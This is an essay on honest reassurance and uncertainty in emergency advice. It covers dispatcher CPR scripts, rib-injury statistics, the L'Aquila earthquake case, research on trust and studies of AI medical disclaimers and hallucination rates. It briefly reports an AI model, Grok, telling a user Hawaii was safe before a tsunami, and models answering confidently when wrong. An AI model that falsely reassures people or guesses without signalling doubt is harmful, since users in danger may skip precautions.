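> I'm sorry to hear your husband isn't feeling well, and it's understandable that you're worried. Chest tightness can have many causes, including acid reflux, muscle strain, anxiety and, less commonly, heart problems. Since his discomfort began after dinner, heartburn is a reasonable possibility, and some people find that an antacid and sitting upright help. However, I can't diagnose him, and it's important to monitor his symptoms. Warning signs include pain spreading to the arm or jaw, shortness of breath, sweating and nausea, although not everyone has these. If he develops any of them, or if you are concerned, you may want to consider seeking medical attention or calling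 emergency services.

Almost every statement in the reply is true, but it mentions emergency services only in the last three of its 110 words, nearly half a minute into reading at a normal pace. By then she has read about antacids, which are easier to try and will please her husband. The phrase "you may want to consider" has the same weakness as "do you want to do CPR?" because it makes the call depend on her wishes. The reply also tells her to act if she is concerned, but she was already concerned and wrote to find out whether she should be.

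The same advice fits into a first line, a next step and a reason:

> Call an ambulance now and tell them he has chest pain. Have him sit down and rest while you wait. This is probably heartburn, but a heart attack can feel the same and can kill within the hour.

This version has 38 words, and she could stop after the first four and still do the right thing. The next step gives her something to do for him and keeps him from going to bed. The reason includes the point that he may well be right about the heartburn, so she has an answer when he objects. The reason has no figure because the assistant may not have a good one for people who ask from home. If it does, "about 2 in 100 people like him are having a heart attack" belongs in the third sentence.

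This version leaves out the list of warning signs because none of them would change what she should do now. The assistant can ask about them once she has called, when the answers might help the dispatcher. As soon as she confirms that help is coming, it should also tell her that if he collapses and isn't breathing normally, she should tell the dispatcher and start chest compressions.

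## Reassurance and accuracy

The short answer to the woman whose husband has a tight chest includes some reassurance, that he probably has heartburn. This is true, and it doesn't stop her from calling an ambulance. If he then collapses and she starts pressing on his chest, she may ask whether she is hurting him and whether he will live. The most soothing answers are "no" and "yes", but either could be false. Dispatcher trainers have dealt with the first question for years, and some teach an answer that is untrue for many patients.

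### Five ways of calming someone

Comfort is support that makes no claim about the danger. True reassurance is a fact that reduces fear. A misleading omission is a true statement that leaves out something the listener needs in order to decide. False reassurance is calming language that leaves the listener believing the risk is smaller than the evidence shows, even if the speaker is sincere. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to believe.

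| Kind | What an adviser might tell the woman | Why it counts as this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | "I'll keep answering for as long as you need me." | It offers support and makes no claim about her husband's condition. |
| True reassurance | "You can do chest compressions without any training." | It is true and removes a fear that could slow her down. |
| Misleading omission | "A tight chest after dinner is often heartburn." | It is true but leaves out the heart attack, which is the reason to call. |
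| False reassurance | "He's only 52, so it won't be his heart." | The adviser may believe it, but the evidence doesn't support it. |
| Lying | "Those symptoms rule out a heart attack." | The adviser knows that they don't. |

These categories overlap, because an omission or a lie also gives false reassurance when it calms someone who has reason to be afraid. The husband could die at home after hearing any of the last three sentences. Whoever has to fix the problem still needs to know whether the adviser was sincerely mistaken and needs better information, or was lying and needs a different policy.

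Dispatchers can comfort people without saying anything false. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, a call-taker describes telling frightened callers "I'm going to be here with you". The Medical College of Wisconsin's *CPR Prearrival Script*, which never mentions injury, has dispatchers tell callers "Help is on the way" and "I'll stay on the line", and praise them after every 50 compressions.

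Reassurance can contain factual claims, so an AI assistant can't simply copy lines such as "Help is on the way." A woman who read that on her phone might think the assistant had called an ambulance and not call one herself, which could be fatal.

True reassurance seems to help people act. In a simulation described in *Drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator*, volunteers had to fetch a defibrillator delivered by drone. One said that it "didn't feel scary at all" because the dispatcher had said it was safe. Short encouragement also seemed to improve chest compressions, but people stopped pressing to listen to long explanations.

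### How often compressions injure people

Many people who get CPR instructions over the phone are helping someone whose heart is still beating. White, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, studied 1,700 adults in King County, Washington, for whom dispatchers had begun CPR instructions. Of these, 762 (45%) were not in cardiac arrest. Often the compressions never started, perhaps because the patient had woken up or begun to breathe normally, but 313 of the 762 received them.

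The researchers got complete information on 247 of those 313. Twenty-nine (12%) had discomfort, and six (2%) had injuries that CPR had likely or possibly caused. Five of the 247 had a fracture, and none had internal organ damage.

Other accounts of the same study give different numbers. The American Heart Association's press release, republished as Medical Xpress' *Dispatcher-assisted bystander CPR best choice for possible cardiac arrest signs* (2009), reports 22 people with discomfort and four with fractures. The press release most likely includes only harm "probably" due to CPR, while the paper's summary also includes possible cases. One of the four fractures happened when someone moved the patient from the bed to the floor, before any compressions.

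Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, reviewed five studies, including White's, with a total of 1,031 patients who were not in arrest. They report that nine people (less than 1%) had injuries and that compressions caused none of the deaths. Their detailed results divide the nine into seven injuries and two complications classed as a "risk of injury". One of the seven injuries was a rib fracture from a fall.

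That rate is less than half of White's, but the difference comes mainly from how thoroughly the researchers checked for injuries. The 1,031 patients include 66 from White's study whom White's team could not fully follow up, and 417 from a Japanese study that used fire department records and reported no complications. Researchers searched medical records specifically for injuries in only three of the five studies. Among the 345 people with outcome data in those three studies, Williamson and colleagues counted seven with an injury or complication, which is 2%, the same as White's figure.

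The true rate may be higher than 2%, because a cracked rib can go unnoticed without a scan. Williamson and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Most patients whose compressions were timed received them for less than five minutes, and none of the studies looked separately at frail old people, whose ribs probably break more easily. But the evidence suggests that a few minutes of unnecessary compressions rarely cause serious harm.

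CPR injuries are much more common in people whose hearts really have stopped. Williamson and colleagues mention injury rates of 30% to 45%, but the meta-analysis they cite found higher ones. In that meta-analysis, *Rib fractures and other injuries after cardiopulmonary resuscitation for non-traumatic cardiac arrest*, Van Wijck, Prins and colleagues (2024) combined 74 studies of 16,629 patients. They estimate that 60% had some injury from CPR, 55% had at least one broken rib, 24% had a broken breastbone, and about 3% had a liver injury.

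| Patients | Injured | How researchers found the injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Not in arrest: 247 in White and colleagues' study | 2%, plus 12% with discomfort | Hospital records, emergency reports and phone interviews |
| Not in arrest: 1,031 in Williamson and colleagues' review | Under 1% | Mostly routine records, with many patients not followed up |
| In arrest: 16,629 in Van Wijck and colleagues' review | 60%, including 55% with a broken rib | Mainly autopsies and CT scans |

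Detection also explains part of this gap, because Van Wijck and colleagues included only patients who had an autopsy or a scan that could reveal injuries. Some had also received compressions from a machine, which cause injuries more often than manual compressions. People in arrest also usually receive compressions for longer. The rate is high even among patients whose hearts restarted. *Rib fractures after chest compressions for cardiac arrest* reports broken ribs in half of such patients who were in intensive care and had a chest scan.

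### What trainers tell dispatchers to say

CARES's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from an American cardiac arrest registry, acknowledges that some rescuers are afraid of hurting the patient and advises that dispatchers "should assure them they won't hurt the patient". The guide's next paragraph cites White's study, which reported six injuries. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Dispatcher-Assisted Bystander CPR Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same advice, although the college's own script does not include this reassurance.

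The Arizona Department of Health Services' *Sample Protocols for Identifying Cardiac Arrest and Providing Telephone-Assisted CPR Instructions* goes further and tells dispatchers that CPR "is not harmful", even to people who are not in cardiac arrest. It also misreports White's six injuries as six fractures. *CPR LifeLinks Toolkit*, an American guide for dispatch centers, recommends the same reassurance for callers who are afraid to move someone to the floor, although one of the King County patients broke a bone while being moved that way.

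"You won't hurt him" is nearly true of patients who are not in arrest if "hurt" means "injure", because about 98% of them have no known injury. It is less accurate if "hurt" includes soreness. For patients in arrest, it is false more often than true. If everyone in arrest in King County had received compressions, and ribs had broken at the rates found in the two groups of studies, about 42% of all the people who received compressions would have had a broken rib. The dispatcher can't tell during the call whether the patient is in arrest.

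CARES also gives dispatchers a better sentence: "the real risk is not doing CPR." The caller has to decide before anyone knows whether the patient's heart is beating, and for someone who is unconscious and not breathing normally, waiting is more dangerous than starting. The sentence therefore describes the choice accurately even if the patient's heart turns out to be beating, in which case a lack of compressions would not have endangered him.

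As a rough calculation, suppose that 1,000 people are unconscious and not breathing normally, and that 550 of them are in cardiac arrest, as in King County. *The Integration of Live Video Tools to Help Bystanders* (Morand, Larribau and colleagues, 2023) cites figures that suggest survival of 13.6% with bystander CPR and 7.3% without. If CPR accounts for the whole difference, compressions would save about 35 of the 550. If the other 450 also received compressions, about nine of them would have a fracture. Around 300 of the people in arrest would also have broken ribs, but nearly all of them would have died without CPR.

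A dispatcher could therefore answer the frightened caller honestly: "You might crack a rib, and ribs heal. If his heart has stopped, he'll die without this. Keep pushing." The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR (T-CPR) Advisory Statement FAQ* likewise compares "almost certain death" with rare lasting harm. An expert quoted by APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, says that even if the patient has some other problem, the chances of hurting somebody are "very, very small". This is accurate because she limits it to people who are not in cardiac arrest.

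The dispatcher doesn't have to mention in the first instruction that chest compressions can crack a rib. Leaving this out for ten seconds doesn't mislead anyone, because no reasonable caller would refuse to start because of that risk. The warning becomes important when the caller asks, or shortly before a rib might crack.

### The argument for a helpful untruth

Someone could accept all of these figures and still defend "you won't hurt him". The caller has seconds to act, the patient may be dying, and a discussion of fractures could cost him his life. The argument has four premises:

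1. The truth would stop some callers from acting, or slow them down.
2. The untruth gets them to act.
3. The lives it saves matter more than the wrong of deceiving someone.
4. People go on trusting dispatchers afterwards.

If all four premises are true, honesty in this case seems to serve the dispatcher's conscience and harm the patient. Few people would want a dispatcher to let a man die rather than tell his wife a small lie. But the premises are mostly claims about how people behave, and researchers have tested some of them.

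### Whether the truth stops people from acting

Officials who hold back bad news often say they want to prevent panic. Enrico Quarantelli, an American sociologist who began studying panic in the early 1950s, found that people in disasters seldom flee wildly without regard for others. Far more often, they look for their families, help strangers and leave in a fairly orderly way, and many are slow to leave at all. Panic of this kind is most likely when people think their only way out is closing.

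In *To Prevent 'Panic' in an Underground Emergency* (1991), Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime compared different kinds of warning in five evacuations of a metro station in Newcastle, England. When only a bell rang, many passengers waited or carried on with their journeys. They left much faster, and without panicking, when they heard announcements about what had happened and where to go.

Calming announcements can be deadly. On September 11, 2001, after the first plane hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center, an announcer in the South Tower told people that their building was safe and that they could stay in or return to their offices. The 9/11 Commission found that some people turned back. The second plane hit the South Tower minutes later. The reassurance was false, but the announcer almost certainly believed it.

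Research on crowds may not apply to emergency calls, where the caller has to do something frightening to one person. In *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026) analyzed 200 Scottish emergency calls in which call-handlers gave CPR instructions. Callers they judged to be panicking were not significantly slower to start. Upset callers took longer to get the patient flat, and angry callers took longer to begin compressions.

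*Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* (Tuffley, Folke and colleagues, 2023) reports that 10.0% of emotionally stressed callers refused CPR, compared with 5.9% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Extreme distress may matter more. Farquharson and colleagues cite a study in which the 8% of callers who were hysterical were significantly less likely to perform CPR. Strong emotion can therefore interfere with CPR, but most upset callers still act.

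Fear of hurting the patient is a more direct test of the premise. Only 8.5% of the Scottish callers expressed this fear, but they took a median of 110 seconds to start compressions after the instruction, compared with 51 seconds for everyone else. The 110-second figure is very uncertain because it comes from at most 17 calls. These callers also took longer to get the patient flat, at 92 seconds compared with 36.

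Surveys suggest that this fear is far more common. Morand and colleagues cite one in which 63.1% of respondents named it as a barrier to CPR on an older adult and 50.9% as a barrier to CPR on a child. *The psychological and behavioural factors associated with laypeople initiating CPR*, a systematic review, includes a study of real emergencies that found it in only 3% of calls. People may overestimate how much the fear would affect them, or feel it during a call without mentioning it. Nearly all of the call-handlers in Farquharson and colleagues' earlier interviews named it as a main barrier.

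The fear matters, but these studies don't show that telling callers the truth causes it. The callers were afraid before anyone told them about fractures. A true answer might calm them by showing that the harm they fear is mild and that the alternative is much worse.

However, in experiments published in 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that openly describing the drawbacks of an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine made people less willing to take it. More than 13,000 Americans and Danes took part. A caller who hears about broken ribs might hesitate in the same way, so the first premise could be true for some people.

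### Whether the untruth works and what it could save

Petersen's team also tested vague, reassuring descriptions of the vaccine, which did not make people more willing to take it and lowered trust in health authorities. This result may not apply to emergencies, because callers don't have the time those readers had to notice what was missing. Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing "you won't hurt him" with "you might crack a rib, but he'll die without this."

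Such a trial would have to measure whether callers keep going as well as whether they start. The untruth might get a hesitant wife to begin sooner, but then lead her to stop when she feels a rib give way. The honest sentence prepares her for the rib breaking. Call-handlers know that this happens. One whom Farquharson and colleagues interviewed described the job as telling carers to "drag them off the bed and crack their sternum while doing CPR".

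We can still estimate how many lives the untruth might save. Farquharson and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of survival falls by 10% for every minute without CPR. If about one patient in ten survives, a one-minute delay lowers the chance by roughly one percentage point. If the untruth saved a full minute for each of the 8.5% of callers who fear doing harm, it would save 0.085 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.85 lives in every 1,000 calls. That would be two or three people a year in Scotland, where crews attempt about 3,100 resuscitations annually.

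Saving two or three lives a year would justify a good deal of embarrassment about a lie, but that estimate applies only if the alternative is to leave the caller's fear unanswered. If the true sentence saves 50 of the 60 seconds, the lie saves only about 0.14 more lives per 1,000 calls, or one more life in Scotland every two or three years. If the true sentence also stops people from giving up when a rib cracks, it could save more lives than the lie.

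The philosopher Sissela Bok argues in her 1978 book *Lying* that anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful way to achieve the same end. This is hard when no good alternative exists, as when someone hides a refugee from the police. In this case, a truthful reassurance takes about five seconds to say. The argument for a false one therefore depends on it working better than the truthful one, and nobody has measured whether it does.

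### Whether trust survives

Patients and their relatives are the people most likely to learn the truth. A survivor will wake up with a sore chest and may see the fractures on a scan. Most would surely forgive the dispatcher, and many would never think about it. Researchers have not followed up with callers to check this, so the best evidence comes from experiments involving money.

In one such experiment, published in 2006, Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play repeatedly with a partner who at first kept all the money. Trust recovered if the partner then behaved well, but it never fully recovered if the partner had also deceived them. This suggests that people find it harder to forgive deception than bad behavior alone.

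In other experiments, reported in *Prosocial Lies* (2015), Levine and Schweitzer found that people trusted someone more with their money after that person had told a lie to benefit somebody else. Participants took the lie as a sign of good will. But they were less willing to rely on the liar's word when they needed accurate information.

Callers need to trust both an adviser's goodwill and its honesty, but they ask about a small risk to get accurate information. A friend who tells kind lies may be trustworthy with money but a bad person to ask about chest pain. Levine later found that people tend to approve of deception when the truth would cause pain and the listener couldn't use it. Both conditions may hold for a dying man who asks whether he had a stupid accident, but the second doesn't hold for a woman doing chest compressions, because she can use the information that a cracked rib is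 no reason to stop.

### What officials told people in L'Aquila

The case of L'Aquila, Italy, shows how much harm official reassurance can do. Hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area in early 2009, and a local laboratory technician alarmed people by predicting a large one. A national commission of experts on major risks met in the city on March 31. The day before, in a phone call that investigators recorded, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department had described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

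Shortly before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. When the reporter suggested that everyone could relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

His explanation was wrong. Small tremors release only a tiny fraction of the energy of a large earthquake, and a swarm of them temporarily makes a large earthquake more likely. The minutes of the meeting show that the experts thought a large earthquake was unlikely without ruling it out, but the public mostly heard the reassurance.

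At 3:32 a.m. on April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Two noticeable tremors had come a few hours earlier. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally went outside after a tremor and spent the night in a square or a car. Relatives of the dead testified that their families had stayed indoors this time because officials had told them the tremors were harmless.

The prosecutors' case concerned a careless assessment of the risk and the reassurance that went with it, although newspapers around the world reported that Italy had put scientists on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six experts, but it upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths and reduced his sentence to two years. Italy's highest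 court confirmed the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction in November 2015.

The appeals court distinguished between experts who had discussed an uncertain risk among themselves and an official who had told the public there was no risk. It is hard to know how many people died because of what he said. Grieving relatives may remember the interview as more decisive than it was, and some families would have stayed in bed on a cold April night anyway. But the courts accepted that, in at least some cases, his reassurance had led people to give up a precaution that would have saved them.

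De Bernardinis could have been honest without ordering an evacuation. An international commission that the Italian government set up after the earthquake noted that even when a swarm raises the chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold, the chance usually stays below 1% a day. Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi concluded in a 2010 study that the risk in L'Aquila had not justified evacuating the city. De Bernardinis could have said: "A large earthquake is unlikely, but we can't rule it out. If your house is old or you usually sleep outside after a tremor, you have good reason to sleep outside tonight."

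L'Aquila is an imperfect test of the argument for helpful untruths. De Bernardinis may have believed what he said, and his words encouraged people to do nothing, whereas the dispatcher's untruth encourages people to act. An untruth can kill people if it discourages a precaution, but it usually does little harm if it prompts a needless one. "It's nothing, go to bed" is therefore much worse than "you won't hurt him", even though both understate a risk.

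### The case against over-reassuring

*Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, a manual that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published since 2002, advises officials not to over-reassure people, because it is easier to announce later that things are better than expected than to admit that they are worse. It also advises officials to acknowledge people's fears and give them something useful to do, and notes that panic is rarer than most people imagine.

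Much of this advice resembles the work of Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant who often wrote with the psychiatrist Jody Lanard. Sandman compares people's feelings about a risk to a seesaw. When people are torn between worry and calm, an official who sits on the calm side pushes them toward worry, while one who shows concern leaves them room to find their own reasons to be calm.

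Sandman and Lanard also recommend putting good news in a subordinate clause. "Although this is probably heartburn, call an ambulance now" follows their advice. "This is probably heartburn, although you could call an ambulance" contains nearly the same facts but makes the reassurance the main point.

Sandman and Lanard's more controversial advice is to err on the alarming side. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than many officials had feared, and in 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the World Health Organization and governments of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. Defenders replied that the officials had acted reasonably on what they knew at the time. Both sides can be partly right, because a precaution can be sensible in advance and still damage trust when the danger doesn't appear.

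A deeper objection is that deliberate overstatement is also deception. If an adviser may not understate a risk, there seems to be no good reason to let it overstate one. Erring on the side of alarm makes sense when deciding whether to act, but less sense when describing how likely something is. An assistant that thinks there is a 2% chance someone is having a heart attack can firmly tell them to call an ambulance, but it shouldn't say they are probably having a heart attack.

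The crisis manuals also rest on weaker evidence than their confident tone suggests. Much of it comes from experience and from studies of past disasters, where officials who reassured people too much are easy to find. Officials whose similar reassurance turned out to be right get little attention. For example, most swarms of small earthquakes end without a large one, and officials who correctly say so are not put on trial. We therefore can't use L'Aquila to estimate how often reassurance goes wrong, but it does show that officials who claim certainty they don't have put other people's lives at risk.

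### When one adviser speaks to millions

A dispatcher who tells a white lie is making a decision about one caller, with some clues from the caller's voice and surroundings. An AI assistant that tells the same lie is applying a policy to everyone who writes something similar, including a wife kneeling beside her husband, a nurse checking a fact, a student preparing for a first-aid exam and someone who faced the same emergency last week. The assistant often can't tell them apart, and the lie doesn't help most of them.

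The false reassurance also leaves a written record. The wife can reread the conversation after a doctor tells her about the broken ribs, and show it to other people. She might also ask the same assistant whether compressions often break ribs. The assistant would then have to contradict what it told her or lie again, this time when she is no longer in an emergency.

Lying could do the most harm to people who are never lied to. Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant about a symptom, and 200 of them are in danger. The assistant correctly tells 5,000 people that they are safe and mistakenly tells 5 of the 200 the same thing. Someone who hears "you're safe" then has a 5 in 5,005 chance of being in danger, or about 0.1%. This is below the threshold of about 0.5% for going to hospital in the chest pain example, so this person can stay at home.

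Now suppose that the assistant also says "you're safe" to another 45 people it knows are in danger, because they seem too frightened to hear the truth and help is already on the way. Of the 5,050 people who hear those words, 50 are now in danger, or about 1%, which is twice the threshold. Anyone who knew about the policy and had no other information should therefore go to hospital even after being told that they were safe, so the lies, though fewer than one in a hundred of the reassurances, would make the 5,000 true ones useless.

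Scale also strengthens the case for lying, because saving two or three lives a year in Scotland could mean saving thousands worldwide. If a good trial found that telling people the truth about rib injuries led many more of them to refuse to perform CPR, it would be hard to defend telling them on the ground that lying is wrong in general. AI companies that forbid their models to tell even white lies would then have to justify that rule to the families of people who died. There is no such finding at present, and an assistant can tell the truth in words chosen to keep people doing chest compressions.

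Timing makes accurate reassurance harder for a text assistant than for a dispatcher. A woman doing compressions can't read a reply to "Am I hurting him?", so the assistant has to answer before she starts: "If you feel a rib crack, keep going. Ribs heal." If she can talk to the assistant while she works and asks whether he will live, it can say, "I don't know. What you're doing gives him his best chance. Keep pushing."

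## Uncertainty about the risk and about the adviser

If a woman asks whether her husband will live and an assistant honestly answers "I don't know," she can't tell whether nobody could know or whether a cardiologist would know and the assistant doesn't. Advisers in emergencies often say "we can't be sure" without making clear whether they doubt the evidence or themselves, and a listener who is hoping for good news may hear only that the danger is small.

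### Small risks, unknown risks and mistaken advisers

"The risk is small" describes the danger, "the risk is unknown" describes the evidence, and "I may be wrong" describes the adviser. Any one of these statements can be true while the other two are false or irrelevant.

Suppose a two-year-old falls off a sofa, cries at once and then behaves normally. In 2009 Nathan Kuppermann and colleagues published a study of more than 42,000 children with head injuries. Among those with none of six warning signs, fewer than 1 in 2,000 had a serious brain injury. A doctor who has checked the child and found none of the six can say that the risk is small, because the evidence is good and the doctor has no special reason for self-doubt in this case.

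Suppose a freight train has derailed half a mile from someone's house and is leaking an unidentified chemical that could be harmless or deadly. An adviser can accurately say that the risk is unknown, because no one else knows more, but calling it small would be a guess.

In a third case, a teenager has swallowed 30 tablets, and an assistant reads the blurred label in a photograph as acetaminophen (paracetamol). Thirty tablets of the usual strength can destroy the liver, so the risk is serious and known if the assistant has read the label correctly. The assistant should first tell the family to call for help, then say that it may have misread the label and ask for the name on the box.

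The most dangerous mistake is to treat an unknown risk as a small one. Grok did this when it told a user, before the tsunami waves had arrived, that Hawaii was safe.

An unknown risk can still justify acting. With the illustrative weights from the chest pain example, going to hospital at a risk of p gains 200p − (1 − p) units, or 201p − 1. This gain is linear in p, so only the average risk matters. A man whose risk is 2% gains 3.02 units by going. If another man's risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%, he loses 0.80 units by going at the lower risk and gains 6.84 at the higher one. His average gain is also 3.02 units, so both men should go.

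A question may, however, be worth more to the second man. If the assistant could instantly find out which figure applied to him, it would send him only if his risk was 3.9%, and the average gain would rise by 0.40 to 3.42. That improvement is less than half the trouble of one needless trip, so a short delay could easily cancel it. Uncertainty about the size of the risk is therefore a poor reason to wait.

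### What happens when an adviser admits uncertainty

Doctors and officials often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, people read an estimate of unemployment, tiger numbers or global warming. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range, and some also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

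On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. Trust in the report's writers was the same with or without the range, but fell slightly with the vague sentence. Across all four experiments, however, the range lowered trust in the numbers a little, and the vague sentence lowered it more than three times as much.

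The researchers also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw a range (3.7% to 4.1%) thought the figure was less certain but trusted it just as much. Adding only the word "estimated" did not clearly change how certain readers thought the figure was. It seems that this kind of hedge does not reduce trust because people hardly notice it, which also makes it useless as a warning.

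Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern for a medical risk in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while adding an unquantified statement of uncertainty lowered both. In a second study, a range had an equally small effect on trust when the figures were predictions.

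People disagree more than these averages show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Keeping people's trust is also easier than getting them to understand the uncertainty. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel randomized trials in Norway and the United States, with 995 people in the final analysis. Participants read summaries of a real study of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. The right conclusion was "mixed but more unsure than sure". Some summaries explained this uncertainty in plain language, some used the standard wording of evidence reviewers, and some left it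 out. Half also gave a margin of error.

Plain language helped modestly. In the US trial, 37% of people who read a plain-language explanation judged the certainty correctly, compared with 21% of those who got no explanation. In Norway the figures were 53% and 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the margin of error lowered the correct share to 28% in the United States and 37% in Norway, because more people wrongly decided that the evidence was "very unsure". Of those who saw the margin of error, 73% misread it.

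Uncertainty also made people less willing to act. In the US trial, 36% of those who got neither an explanation nor a margin of error said they would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge, and the share was about 20 points lower among those who got both the plain explanation and the margin. That reluctance may be sensible when the evidence is weak, as it is for glasses, but it would be disastrous in people told to leave a burning building.

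None of these participants was in danger or had to decide quickly. Still, the results suggest that an assistant should give a range if it has one, such as "between 1 and 5 in 100", and should make clear that it is unsure about the danger, not about the instruction. For the derailed train, it could write, "Go indoors and shut the windows. Nobody knows yet what is leaking."

Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the evidence behind it. A range expresses only the first kind. The evidence on chest pain is uncertain because it mostly describes people who went to hospital. A precise-looking range from those patients could mislead someone at home, so an assistant would do better to say that it has no good figure for people in their position.

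### Disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" is the usual way to tell users that an AI model may be wrong, but disclaimers have become rare. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Across all years, only 4.8% of answers about emergencies had one.

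The starting figure is uncertain because it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022. The decline was also uneven. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, still gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, but two of the four models from 2025 gave none.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and models still give that advice almost every time. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real patient questions to four models. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse, and the advice was more pressing for more urgent cases. But the researchers scored each answer by the strongest advice anywhere in it, so an instruction to go to the emergency room counted the same in the last line as in the first. Grok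 3's answers averaged 785 words, which takes more than three minutes to read.

Newer models show a similar gap. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models for advice on 19 mental health cases. About 85% of the answers recommended a professional, but 11% included a disclaimer. Of the 41 models, 21 included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers.

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer because fluent answers can pass for a doctor's advice, but a disclaimer on every answer doesn't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong. If all 1,000 carry the same disclaimer, a reader still faces a 5% chance of a wrong answer. If the assistant instead flags 100 answers as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones, people can see which answers to check, because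 40% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with about 1% of the others.

Longer warnings have a similar weakness. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026), Zhou, Tu and colleagues report a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" below sample health conversations. The other four groups first read a series of cards about the risks of AI models. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how the models work.

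The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones, while the explanations had no clear effect. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without. Many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

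Some of the lost trust was probably undeserved. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. That could be useful on an ordinary day, but in an emergency nobody has time to read a series of cards, and someone who trusts the assistant less without knowing what else to do may hesitate. The study doesn't show whether the standard line has any effect, because every group saw it. Its scenarios also covered matters such as arthritis and healthy eating, which are far from emergencies.

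### How often models guess

To flag doubtful answers, a model has to recognize what it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with hard factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it declines. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum settings. In November, the firm put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

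A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm's overall score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can work out the rest.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | about 21% |

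Opus 5.5 got the most questions right, but about one in five of the answers it gave was wrong. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, Carbon is best. Argon's extra caution is worthwhile only if the harm is about four times the good, which could easily be true of a drug dose for a child.

Basic first aid is much better known than the facts in this test, so these percentages don't measure how often models give wrong instructions for CPR. They are more relevant to questions such as whether an unfamiliar plant is poisonous. A model without the answer can still respond, "I can't identify this plant. Call the poison line now."

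Users also can't rely on a model's tone to spot a guess. ChatGPT Health was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and models often use words that don't match the probabilities they are given.

### Following a machine that has just failed

People may keep following an adviser even after seeing it make a mistake. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech published what they believed was the first study of how far people trust a robot in an emergency. A robot guided each volunteer to a meeting room, but for half of them it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteer was inside the meeting room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. Outside the meeting room, the robot pointed toward an unfamiliar doorway at the back, although the volunteers had come in through a clearly marked exit.

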